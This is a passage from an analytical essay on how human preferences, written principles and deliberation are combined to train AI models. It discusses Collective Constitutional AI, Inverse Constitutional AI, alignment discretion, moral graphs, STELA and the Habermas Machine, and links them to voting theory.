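The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it answered. This pushed most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Each principle then has roughly an equal vote again. As with raters who reverse some choices at random, the Borda counts keep the same order but the gaps between them shrink. Even if all sixteen principles favoured one of two answers, the score gap would be 0.41, the same as for a 60–40 split among raters.

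Each prompt had only one machine-labelled comparison, so the reward model can average principles only across similar prompts. The same is true of raters when a single rater judges each pair.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote Anthropic's public account of Claude's constitution as it stood in January 2025. That account describes the same lottery, in which the model receives one principle for each critique or comparison and training uses every principle many times. Buyl and colleagues point out that this leaves open how conflicts between principles are resolved. If the inference above is right, the logistic loss resolves them by the same rule it applies to disagreements between people. Anthropic may train its models differently now. To check, an outsider would need to know how often each principle comes up and how many human comparisons are used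 alongside the machine-labelled ones.

### Asking the public for the principles

Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their principles in an ad hoc way for research, and thought a wider group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends.

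Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements. Everyone had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before proposing any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Some removals required judgement. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model has no means of reporting anything.

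To choose among the rest, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. A statement's score is the product of its agreement rates in the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

If one group contains 65% of the participants and the other 35%, a statement with 95% agreement in the larger group and 40% in the smaller has 76% support overall but scores only 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723. If both groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each to pass.

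Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is true in that participants who disagreed still had to live with the result, but the rule requires much more than a majority and gives the smaller opinion group something close to a veto. It does not protect a minority spread evenly across both groups. If one person in ten in each group strongly objects to a statement, the statement still scores 0.81 and passes.

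About half the ideas in the public text also appeared in Anthropic's text. The public text put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the participants mostly wrote in their own words.

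Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same human comparisons for helpfulness.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings fitted to the choices of human judges. The paper's abstract calls the models equivalent on harmlessness, but the text reports that the 22-point gap is only just statistically significant. The gap favours the model trained with Anthropic's constitution, but it is small, since judges would prefer that model about 53% of the time.

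The public model showed less bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes. The two models also handled some questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. These differences are consistent with the written principles, but they do not show that either model follows any particular one. The researchers had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on drafting constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated it.

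Participants agreed about most statements. For the median statement, the split between agreement and disagreement was roughly 87 to 13, ignoring passes. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. The agreement may also reflect how general the statements were. Hardly anyone opposes a respectful AI, but people disagree when respecting one person requires contradicting another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. They also acknowledge leaving trade-offs between principles to the model.

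People may also judge a principle differently on its own than as part of a list. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a paper on deriving principles from people's stated reasons as well as their choices, compared two constitutions produced by different methods. When participants rated the principles one at a time, they did not significantly prefer either set. Factuality was an important reason for preferring one whole constitution to another, yet the factuality principle ranked only tenth out of 20 when rated on its own. Polis also has people vote on statements one at a time.

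The collective process therefore combines views twice. First, people's votes select the principles by a published formula, and anyone can recalculate the result from the published data. Then the selected principles supply the labels for a reward model, and the logistic loss combines those labels. Huang and colleagues saw part of this problem and merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. They noted that the company's text used the word "harmless" six times. But after merging, a statement that barely passed the cut-off counts as much as one that nearly everybody supported. They considered drawing principles in proportion to their consensus scores but did not do so.

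Even so, people answer a different question when they vote on a principle than when they compare two answers. A high-income customer who finds the grant information tedious may click on the answer without it, but still agree that an assistant for college applicants should tell poorer students about financial aid. In Elster's terms, that principle belongs to the forum, because it concerns how the assistant should treat everyone. Huang and colleagues did not test whether people vote more generously on principles than they do when choosing between answers.

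### Extracting principles from choices

Developers can also run the process backwards. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with a set of comparisons and look for the short list of principles that best reproduces them. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads a comparison, including the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
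2. A clustering program groups similar principles together.
3. The researchers keep one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant.
5. The researchers discard principles that get more choices wrong than right or that rarely apply, and keep the best of the rest.

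The researchers then tested the list by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the original choices the model reproduced. This test is weak on ordinary data, because language models already match most raters' preferences and do as well without a list. They therefore reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons, and extracted principles from 65 of the reversed comparisons. On comparisons the method had not used, the language model GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed choices with the list and 27% without it.

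The extracted principles can include ones that no developer would put in a constitution, such as "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity." That principle matched about 57% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes from users, and about 58% in PRISM, and it applied to almost every comparison in both. A preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the relevant choices in AlpacaEval. A reward model fitted to the raw comparisons can learn to prefer long-winded answers without anyone having read that principle. Extracting the principle lets people object to it.

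Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match raters' choices without having influenced them. For example, raters could prefer long answers because those answers contain more facts. They also warn that several different lists of principles may fit the choices equally well. A short list also leaves out much of what goes into a judgement.

The list of principles does not fully determine which answer is chosen either. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways: a language model read the whole list and chose an answer, or each principle voted and the majority won. The two procedures chose the same answer 73% of the time. The language model reproduced 64.5% of the raters' choices and the majority vote 60.7%. Different language models agreed on which answer a given principle favoured 73% of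 the time, while a single model judging twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Rewriting vague principles raised the agreement between the two procedures to 78%.

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, try to capture more of the reasoning behind each choice. They stage a debate between personas who offer competing rationales and extract principles from it, rather than asking once for an explanation. On two benchmarks of creative tasks, the method predicted preferences better on average than several alternatives, including the usual way of extracting principles. Language models also preferred the constitutions it produced. These results suggest that several explanations capture a choice better than one. The name "Democratic" seems generous, however, because the personas are not the raters whose choices the principles are supposed to explain, and those raters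 do not get to confirm or reject the reasons.

### How much the principles leave open

Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion", by analogy with judicial discretion. They sort comparisons into three cases. If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus and leave no room for discretion. If some favour each answer, somebody has to decide which principles matter more. If no principle favours either answer, the principles don't constrain the choice.

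They applied this scheme to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Their principles were the 21 starting statements from the collective constitution project, and GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the comparisons, and in many of the others they gave no guidance.

When the principles were in consensus, human raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because the raters had never seen the 21 principles and weren't required to follow them. The figures also depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when a model is compared with itself, while DeepSeek-V3 did so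 15.6% of the time on HH-RLHF. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-4o to interpret the principles is a limitation.

Their method for ranking principles is more useful. They count how often raters side with each principle when it conflicts with another, and fit scores to the principles with the same logistic formula that reward models use for answers. In HH-RLHF, raters gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle always won. Two reward models trained on the raters' choices ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the raters. Language models tuned with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently, about as many as before tuning. The researchers measured the language models' priorities by having each model choose between two answers, so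 the answers it writes might follow the raters' priorities more closely.

These results support the modest claim that written principles still require judgement but make it possible to see where that judgement enters and which way it goes. Courts also use judgement to apply principles, but Buyl and colleagues note that precedents develop one case at a time, so others can review and correct them. A feedback model's reading of "be respectful" can affect a very large number of conversations at once, and usually nobody reviews it. Readers who see the principles but not the priorities among them would know which values are involved but could not predict the answer when two of them conflict.

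Someone has to choose the priorities. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should decide how much weight different groups' preferences get at each stage of development, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice. Otherwise developers could override public input with technical arguments. The same reasoning applies to the weights on principles.

### Principles that a majority cannot overrule

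Huang and colleagues choose principles for the constitution by public agreement. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue instead that developers should not align AI to aggregated preferences at all. They propose a non-negotiable floor, in which competence is the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a model may pursue it. A model could help write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but could not invent a customer's testimonial. If it cannot help within those limits, it should decline.

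One of Kazeev and Phan's two main arguments is that people say they value accuracy and honesty but tend to reward agreement over correction. OpenAI saw this weakness in ChatGPT users' ratings in 2025. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to judge answers by their results where they can, such as whether medical advice improves health, because flattery does not affect those results.

The other is that majorities sometimes hold preferences that an AI system should not reproduce. They cite surveys in which fewer than half the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable, and in which 68% of Europeans agreed bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They regard such attitudes as understandable adaptations to bad institutions, much as Elster's fox adapts to the height of the grapes. An assistant that reproduced them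 would help sustain those institutions.

Above the floor, the principles leave much room for differences. An assistant should adapt its language and manners to its users, and on questions such as growth versus conservation it should present the range of reasonable views. The test is whether an external standard settles the matter. Facts can show that a claim is wrong and outcomes can show that a plan has failed, but there is no comparable standard for how much people owe their parents.

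Kazeev and Phan consider the democratic objection that norms people have negotiated together have a legitimacy that norms derived from principles lack. They reply that a fair procedure can still produce a bad norm, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever people the developer paid to rate answers. This reply is strong against RLHF on raw comparisons, because the raters were never a public. It is much weaker against a process like that of Huang and colleagues, which had a defined population, an announced rule and a result that people could read. In that case, an objector can ask why a developer's principles should override the public's.

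Kazeev and Phan answer a related objection, that the floor reflects one culture's values, by pointing to its external standards, though they accept that committing to those standards is itself a choice rooted in a tradition. The floor may also exclude less than they want. They hope to keep some majority views out of AI systems, including the acceptance of corporal punishment and the rejection of gay people. Corporal punishment in the home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise same-sex relations, so lawfulness does not obviously exclude these views, although Kazeev and Phan mean by it the predictable application of rules, not obedience to every statute. Accuracy can correct false beliefs about what harms children, but a parent who knows the facts and still believes in smacking has made no factual mistake. Excluding that view requires a moral principle that the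 four commitments do not contain.

One proposal is for developers to publish versions of the floor, with reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. Developers would then be easier to hold to account than they are with raw comparisons, which provide no text to challenge. The proposal leaves open who would rule on the challenges, and a developer that did so alone would be judging objections to its own constitution.

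## What changes when people reflect or deliberate before they judge?

People can argue about written principles, but somebody has usually drafted them before the argument starts. Deliberation-filtered feedback has people deliberate before they judge, though the term covers a wide range of methods. *Community Models*, the Collective Intelligence Project's post about its work with Anthropic, describes Collective Constitutional AI as deliberative, although participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them. Other researchers have asked more of participants, from spending 15 minutes answering a chatbot's questions to joining a moderated video call with strangers.

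### Reflecting with a chatbot

The lightest method adds a conversation before the labelling. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested one with 21 people from the University of Waterloo. Participants watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and judged whether it behaved "respectfully". The conversation took about 16 minutes and went as follows:

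1. The system shows a few varied episodes, and the person explains whether each one is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person responds. If their idea of respect has changed, they go back over the episodes.
4. The system asks about the episode it is least certain how to label.
5. The language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to label new episodes on that person's behalf.

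A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option harms somebody. In both studies, each participant labelled 50 cases after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues measured how well several models predicted the labels:

| | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
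| Small neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody, 30 labels each | 48% | 77% |

(The scores for respect average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing scores 50%.)

The dialogue helped the language model in both studies, though with nine people the 12-point gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The bottom row is the closest to an ordinary reward model because it pools everyone's labels. Pooling failed completely on respect, which people defined in very different ways, but worked well on the car dilemmas, where they agreed more. On those dilemmas, 30 plain labels from each person predicted their judgements better than the dialogue did.

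Every label in the table came after the dialogue, so the studies cannot show whether reflection changed what anyone chose. The dialogue may have helped only by giving the language model more information about each person. Only seven of the 21 people in one study, and one of the nine in another, revised their view enough to go back over the examples. In interviews, however, several people in the first study said they started with a simple test, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and widened it as they saw cases it handled badly.

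### Judging which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a study that asked people for the values behind their judgements instead of the judgements themselves. The 500 participants were Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions put to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied.

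The interview is meant to find the criteria behind people's slogans. Someone who starts with "pro-choice" might end up saying that the chatbot should help the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy. Someone who starts with religious authority might want it to help her find people in her life with more experience. A chatbot could do both, although the two starting positions conflict. GPT-4 wrote each person's criteria on a "values card", which the person could edit.

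Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a fictional person moving from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in some context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies the second or balances it against something else that matters. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

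Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, A wiser than C, and D wiser than A. Two judgments favour A and only one favours D. But PageRank passes each value's weight on to the values that people judged wiser, so D also receives weight that A has gathered. With the algorithm's usual settings, D gets 41% of the weight and A gets 34%. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted this effect because it lets a value that few people proposed rise to the top if others recognise it as an improvement. In their example, the value that women with experience of the abortion decision most often expressed rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

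When the researchers showed people where their value had ended up in the graph, 89% thought the position fair, and about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The evidence for the graph itself is thinner, because each person judged only three stories. That gave about 1,500 judgements from 500 people, or at most 15 on average for each link. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

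They also found that participants picked values from other questions about as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), and took this as a sign that the values generalise. It could equally mean that the cards are less specific than hoped.

### Discussing chatbot replies in groups

In the studies above, participants did not talk to one another. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight video discussions with 44 people in the United States, two each with women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Before the call, participants rated six to nine chatbot replies for appropriateness and gave reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion, and participants anonymously rated each reply again after talking about it.

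In one exchange, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot first said that the user would probably qualify, then took this back when the user mentioned working as a software engineer for five years. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried about discouraging a person for whom the cost "could be a big thing". The low-income students in the Pell Grant example might have said much the same, but a pairwise comparison would have recorded only that they preferred a different reply.

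Two of the researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said. These rules put much more weight on impartiality, and less on preventing harm, than the rules developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. The set-up probably explains some of the difference, because the researchers had chosen ambiguous replies about the participants' own communities, which gave participants little reason to propose rules about weapons, for example.

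Bergman and colleagues say the process was neither fully deliberative, because they did not ask participants to reach a consensus, nor fully participatory, because participants did not write the rules. They also leave open whether a model trained on these rules would behave better.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) reports a larger study, in which a representative sample of Americans took part in two online "collective dialogues" about how chatbots should handle sensitive subjects such as mental health and suicide. Participants learned about the subject and saw examples, then wrote more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and limits on how a chatbot should pursue the good ones. Nobody could vote on every statement, so the researchers used a model to predict the missing votes, then combined real and predicted votes separately for each demographic group.

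### An AI mediator

The most developed experiment tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher behind the deliberative ideal. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. Each group considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

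Participants spend five minutes writing their opinion in private. One language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the leading drafts, and the participants rank these themselves. They then write private critiques of the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

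In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statement revised after critiques to the first one. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions higher when the machine had access to their critiques than when it didn't.

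The researchers also compared people's positions before and after, using the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a proposal (an 80–20 split gives a gap of 60 points). After mediation, the groups were less divided and support for the majority position grew. Groups did not become less divided when people exchanged opinions directly. This is evidence of convergence, though it doesn't show that the shared position was better than the ones people started with. Some of the convergence could also be the conformity that worried Elster.

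### Does deliberated feedback train a better model?

None of these studies tuned one chatbot on deliberated judgements and an otherwise identical one on raw comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work. Tessler and colleagues trained language models on feedback from people who were deliberating, but they trained the models to mediate and had no counterpart trained on choices made without deliberation.

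*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares two groups of raters in a simulated delivery task. One group learned, through examples, practice and feedback, to judge behaviour by how far it fell short of the best available. The control group did not learn this standard. Reward functions fitted to the trained group's choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Preparing raters can therefore improve what a model learns from them, at least in a task with a known right answer. But the researchers chose the standard, and the raters did not discuss whether it was a good one.

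A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs before and after deliberating, then train a model on each set of judgments. It would also need a group that judged twice without deliberating, because many choices would change even without discussion. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. The two models should also cost the same to train, which would give the model trained on raw judgments many more comparisons. People who had deliberated might well prefer the model trained on deliberated judgments, so the people comparing the models would have to include some who hadn't deliberated.

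### Counting after the talking

Elster predicted that discussion would never do away with counting, and these methods bear him out:

| Method | What people provide | How it becomes one result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective reward design | A dialogue and labels | It doesn't; each person gets a separate model |
| Moral graph | Values, and judgements of which is wiser | A majority vote on each link, then PageRank |
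| STELA | Comments in a discussion | Two researchers write rules, and experts review them |
| Chain of Alignment | Statements and votes | A model fills in missing votes, and researchers combine them by group |
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, critiques and rankings | A voting rule applied to predicted and then actual rankings |

STELA avoids a formal count, which leaves the note-takers to decide which rules to include. A rule was included if either of the two researchers had written it down, however many participants agreed with it.

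Counting votes may even be the most important step in the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to the statements' popularity. It gives the voting rule as the Schulze method, which looks at chains of majority wins and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. Among the 23 voters in the first section, A beats B by only one vote, while the narrowest win in the chain from B through C to A is by three votes, so B wins. Adding a near-copy of a statement can change the outcome with a standard reward model, but it doesn't under this rule.

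In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), John Dryzek and Christian List argued that discussion can also make counting preferences work better. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and discussion may prevent the sets that cause problems from arising. People who still disagree about the answer may come to agree on what they are disagreeing about, such as how cautious a chatbot should be. They can then place the options on a line from least to most cautious, and each person will like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

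Single-peaked preferences guarantee a majority winner when the number of voters is odd. If the voters are lined up by their favourite options, the winner is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone to the left prefer it to any option further right, and together they are a majority. In the same way, the middle voter and everyone to the right prefer it to any option further left.

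Discussion may need to change only a few rankings to remove the cycle among the 23 voters. Only four of them put C last, ranking the options A, B, C. If discussion persuaded these four that C was a compromise between A and B, they would rank the options A, C, B. Everybody's preferences would then be single-peaked on the line A, C, B, and C would win, beating A by 15 votes to 8 and B by 14 to 9. In 2013, List and three co-authors found some support for this idea in data from Deliberative Polls, where a random sample of people discuss an issue with the help of briefing materials. Preferences moved closer to being single-peaked, particularly on issues that had received less public attention.

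Single-peaked preferences do not help much if a Bradley–Terry model then aggregates the comparisons. The hundred raters who compared A, B and C already have such preferences on the line A, B, C. Fifty-five have their peak at A. The other 45 have theirs at B, and single-peakedness allows them to rank A and C in either order. The middle voter's favourite is A, yet the reward model gives B the highest score. More discussion of the kind that Dryzek and List describe would not correct this, because the raters already agree on how the options are arranged along the line.

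Discussion could also change the reward model's choice without changing anybody's first choice. If more than 35 of B's 45 supporters came to prefer A to C, A's average win rate would exceed B's 72.5%, and A would get the top score.

Some questions also fit a single line better than others. Answers to "Should I lend my brother money?" can differ in caution, warmth and length at once, and with two or more independent dimensions, a majority winner is generally no longer guaranteed.

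### Cost and unequal voices

The most obvious objection to deliberation is that it is expensive. Bergman and colleagues paid each participant $150 to judge six to nine replies, or $17 to $25 per reply. At that rate, collecting about 162,000 judgements, the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, would cost between $2.7 million and $4 million, before paying moderators. A large AI company could afford this, but it would also need 36,000 to 54,000 hours of people's time.

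Developers could instead use deliberation on only a small sample of comparisons and let the model generalise. But the logistic loss weights every comparison equally, so 1,000 deliberated comparisons added to 162,000 raw ones would supply about 0.6% of the data. They would have little influence unless the developer gave them extra weight, and the developer would then have to decide how much. Turning the discussion into written rules avoids this problem, but the rules then need interpreting.

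Another objection is that discussion favours people who are good at it. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that some people's reasons carry less weight because of who gives them, and pointed to American juries, where men and higher-status people tend to talk more. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), argued that the usual norms of debate reward calm, general and assertive speech. She wanted deliberation to include other kinds of communication, such as storytelling.

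The Habermas Machine avoids some of the inequality of spoken discussion because people write in private and nobody can interrupt. STELA's moderator made sure people took turns, and its separate groups let people speak with others from their own community. But writing also puts some people at a disadvantage. The essay on AI mediation warns that the model may misjudge the preferences of people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English. If the model's predicted rankings are wrong more often for some members than for others, those members have a weaker vote, even though the voting rule treats all rankings alike.

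Private writing also removes direct contact between people who disagree. Participants in the Habermas Machine never address one another, which may be one reason they find it easier to converge. Cohen, whose ideal is public reasoning among equals, would count the lack of contact as a loss. The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

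### Steering the discussion

Whoever guides people's reflection can also influence where it leads. Blair and colleagues found that the features their system suggested shaped what people came to mean by respect. In STELA, the researchers picked the replies that people discussed. Tessler and colleagues checked whether biases in the AI could explain the shifts in their groups' opinions and concluded that they could not.

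Raw comparisons can be steered too, since the language model writes the options and the developer writes the instructions, but this affects only which answer wins. A mediator can change what people believe, and they may then honestly report the new view as their own. The best protection is to vary the mediator. If groups reach similar conclusions with different models, different prompts and a human facilitator, those conclusions probably came from the participants' own reasons.

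The hardest objection concerns who decides that people have thought enough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats raters' choices as imperfect readings of a "deliberative reward". This is the evaluation that the principal (the party the system learns for) wants a person to apply after taking in all the relevant information. The approach makes sense for a rater who stopped reading before the last paragraph, but on a question such as abortion, it lets the principal decide which information is relevant and what standard to judge it by.

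A developer who dislikes a panel's result can say that the participants needed more time. Suppose each new panel is equally likely to favour A or B. A developer who wants A and can convene up to three panels, stopping when one favours it, gets A 87.5% of the time. This happens even if every panel deliberates properly, because the decision to stop is biased. An open-ended demand for more reflection could become the kind of test that Elster's imagined opponents feared.

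Developers can limit this power by fixing the amount of deliberation in advance, as Tessler and colleagues did with one round of critiques, or by letting participants decide when they are done. Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue to continue until the person confirmed that their view was stable, although they allowed only one repetition in their studies to save time. Developers can also record people's views before and after deliberation, as STELA and the Habermas Machine did. Publishing both sets would let outsiders see where discussion had reversed a result and ask what had been said. Developers would still have to choose which set to train on.
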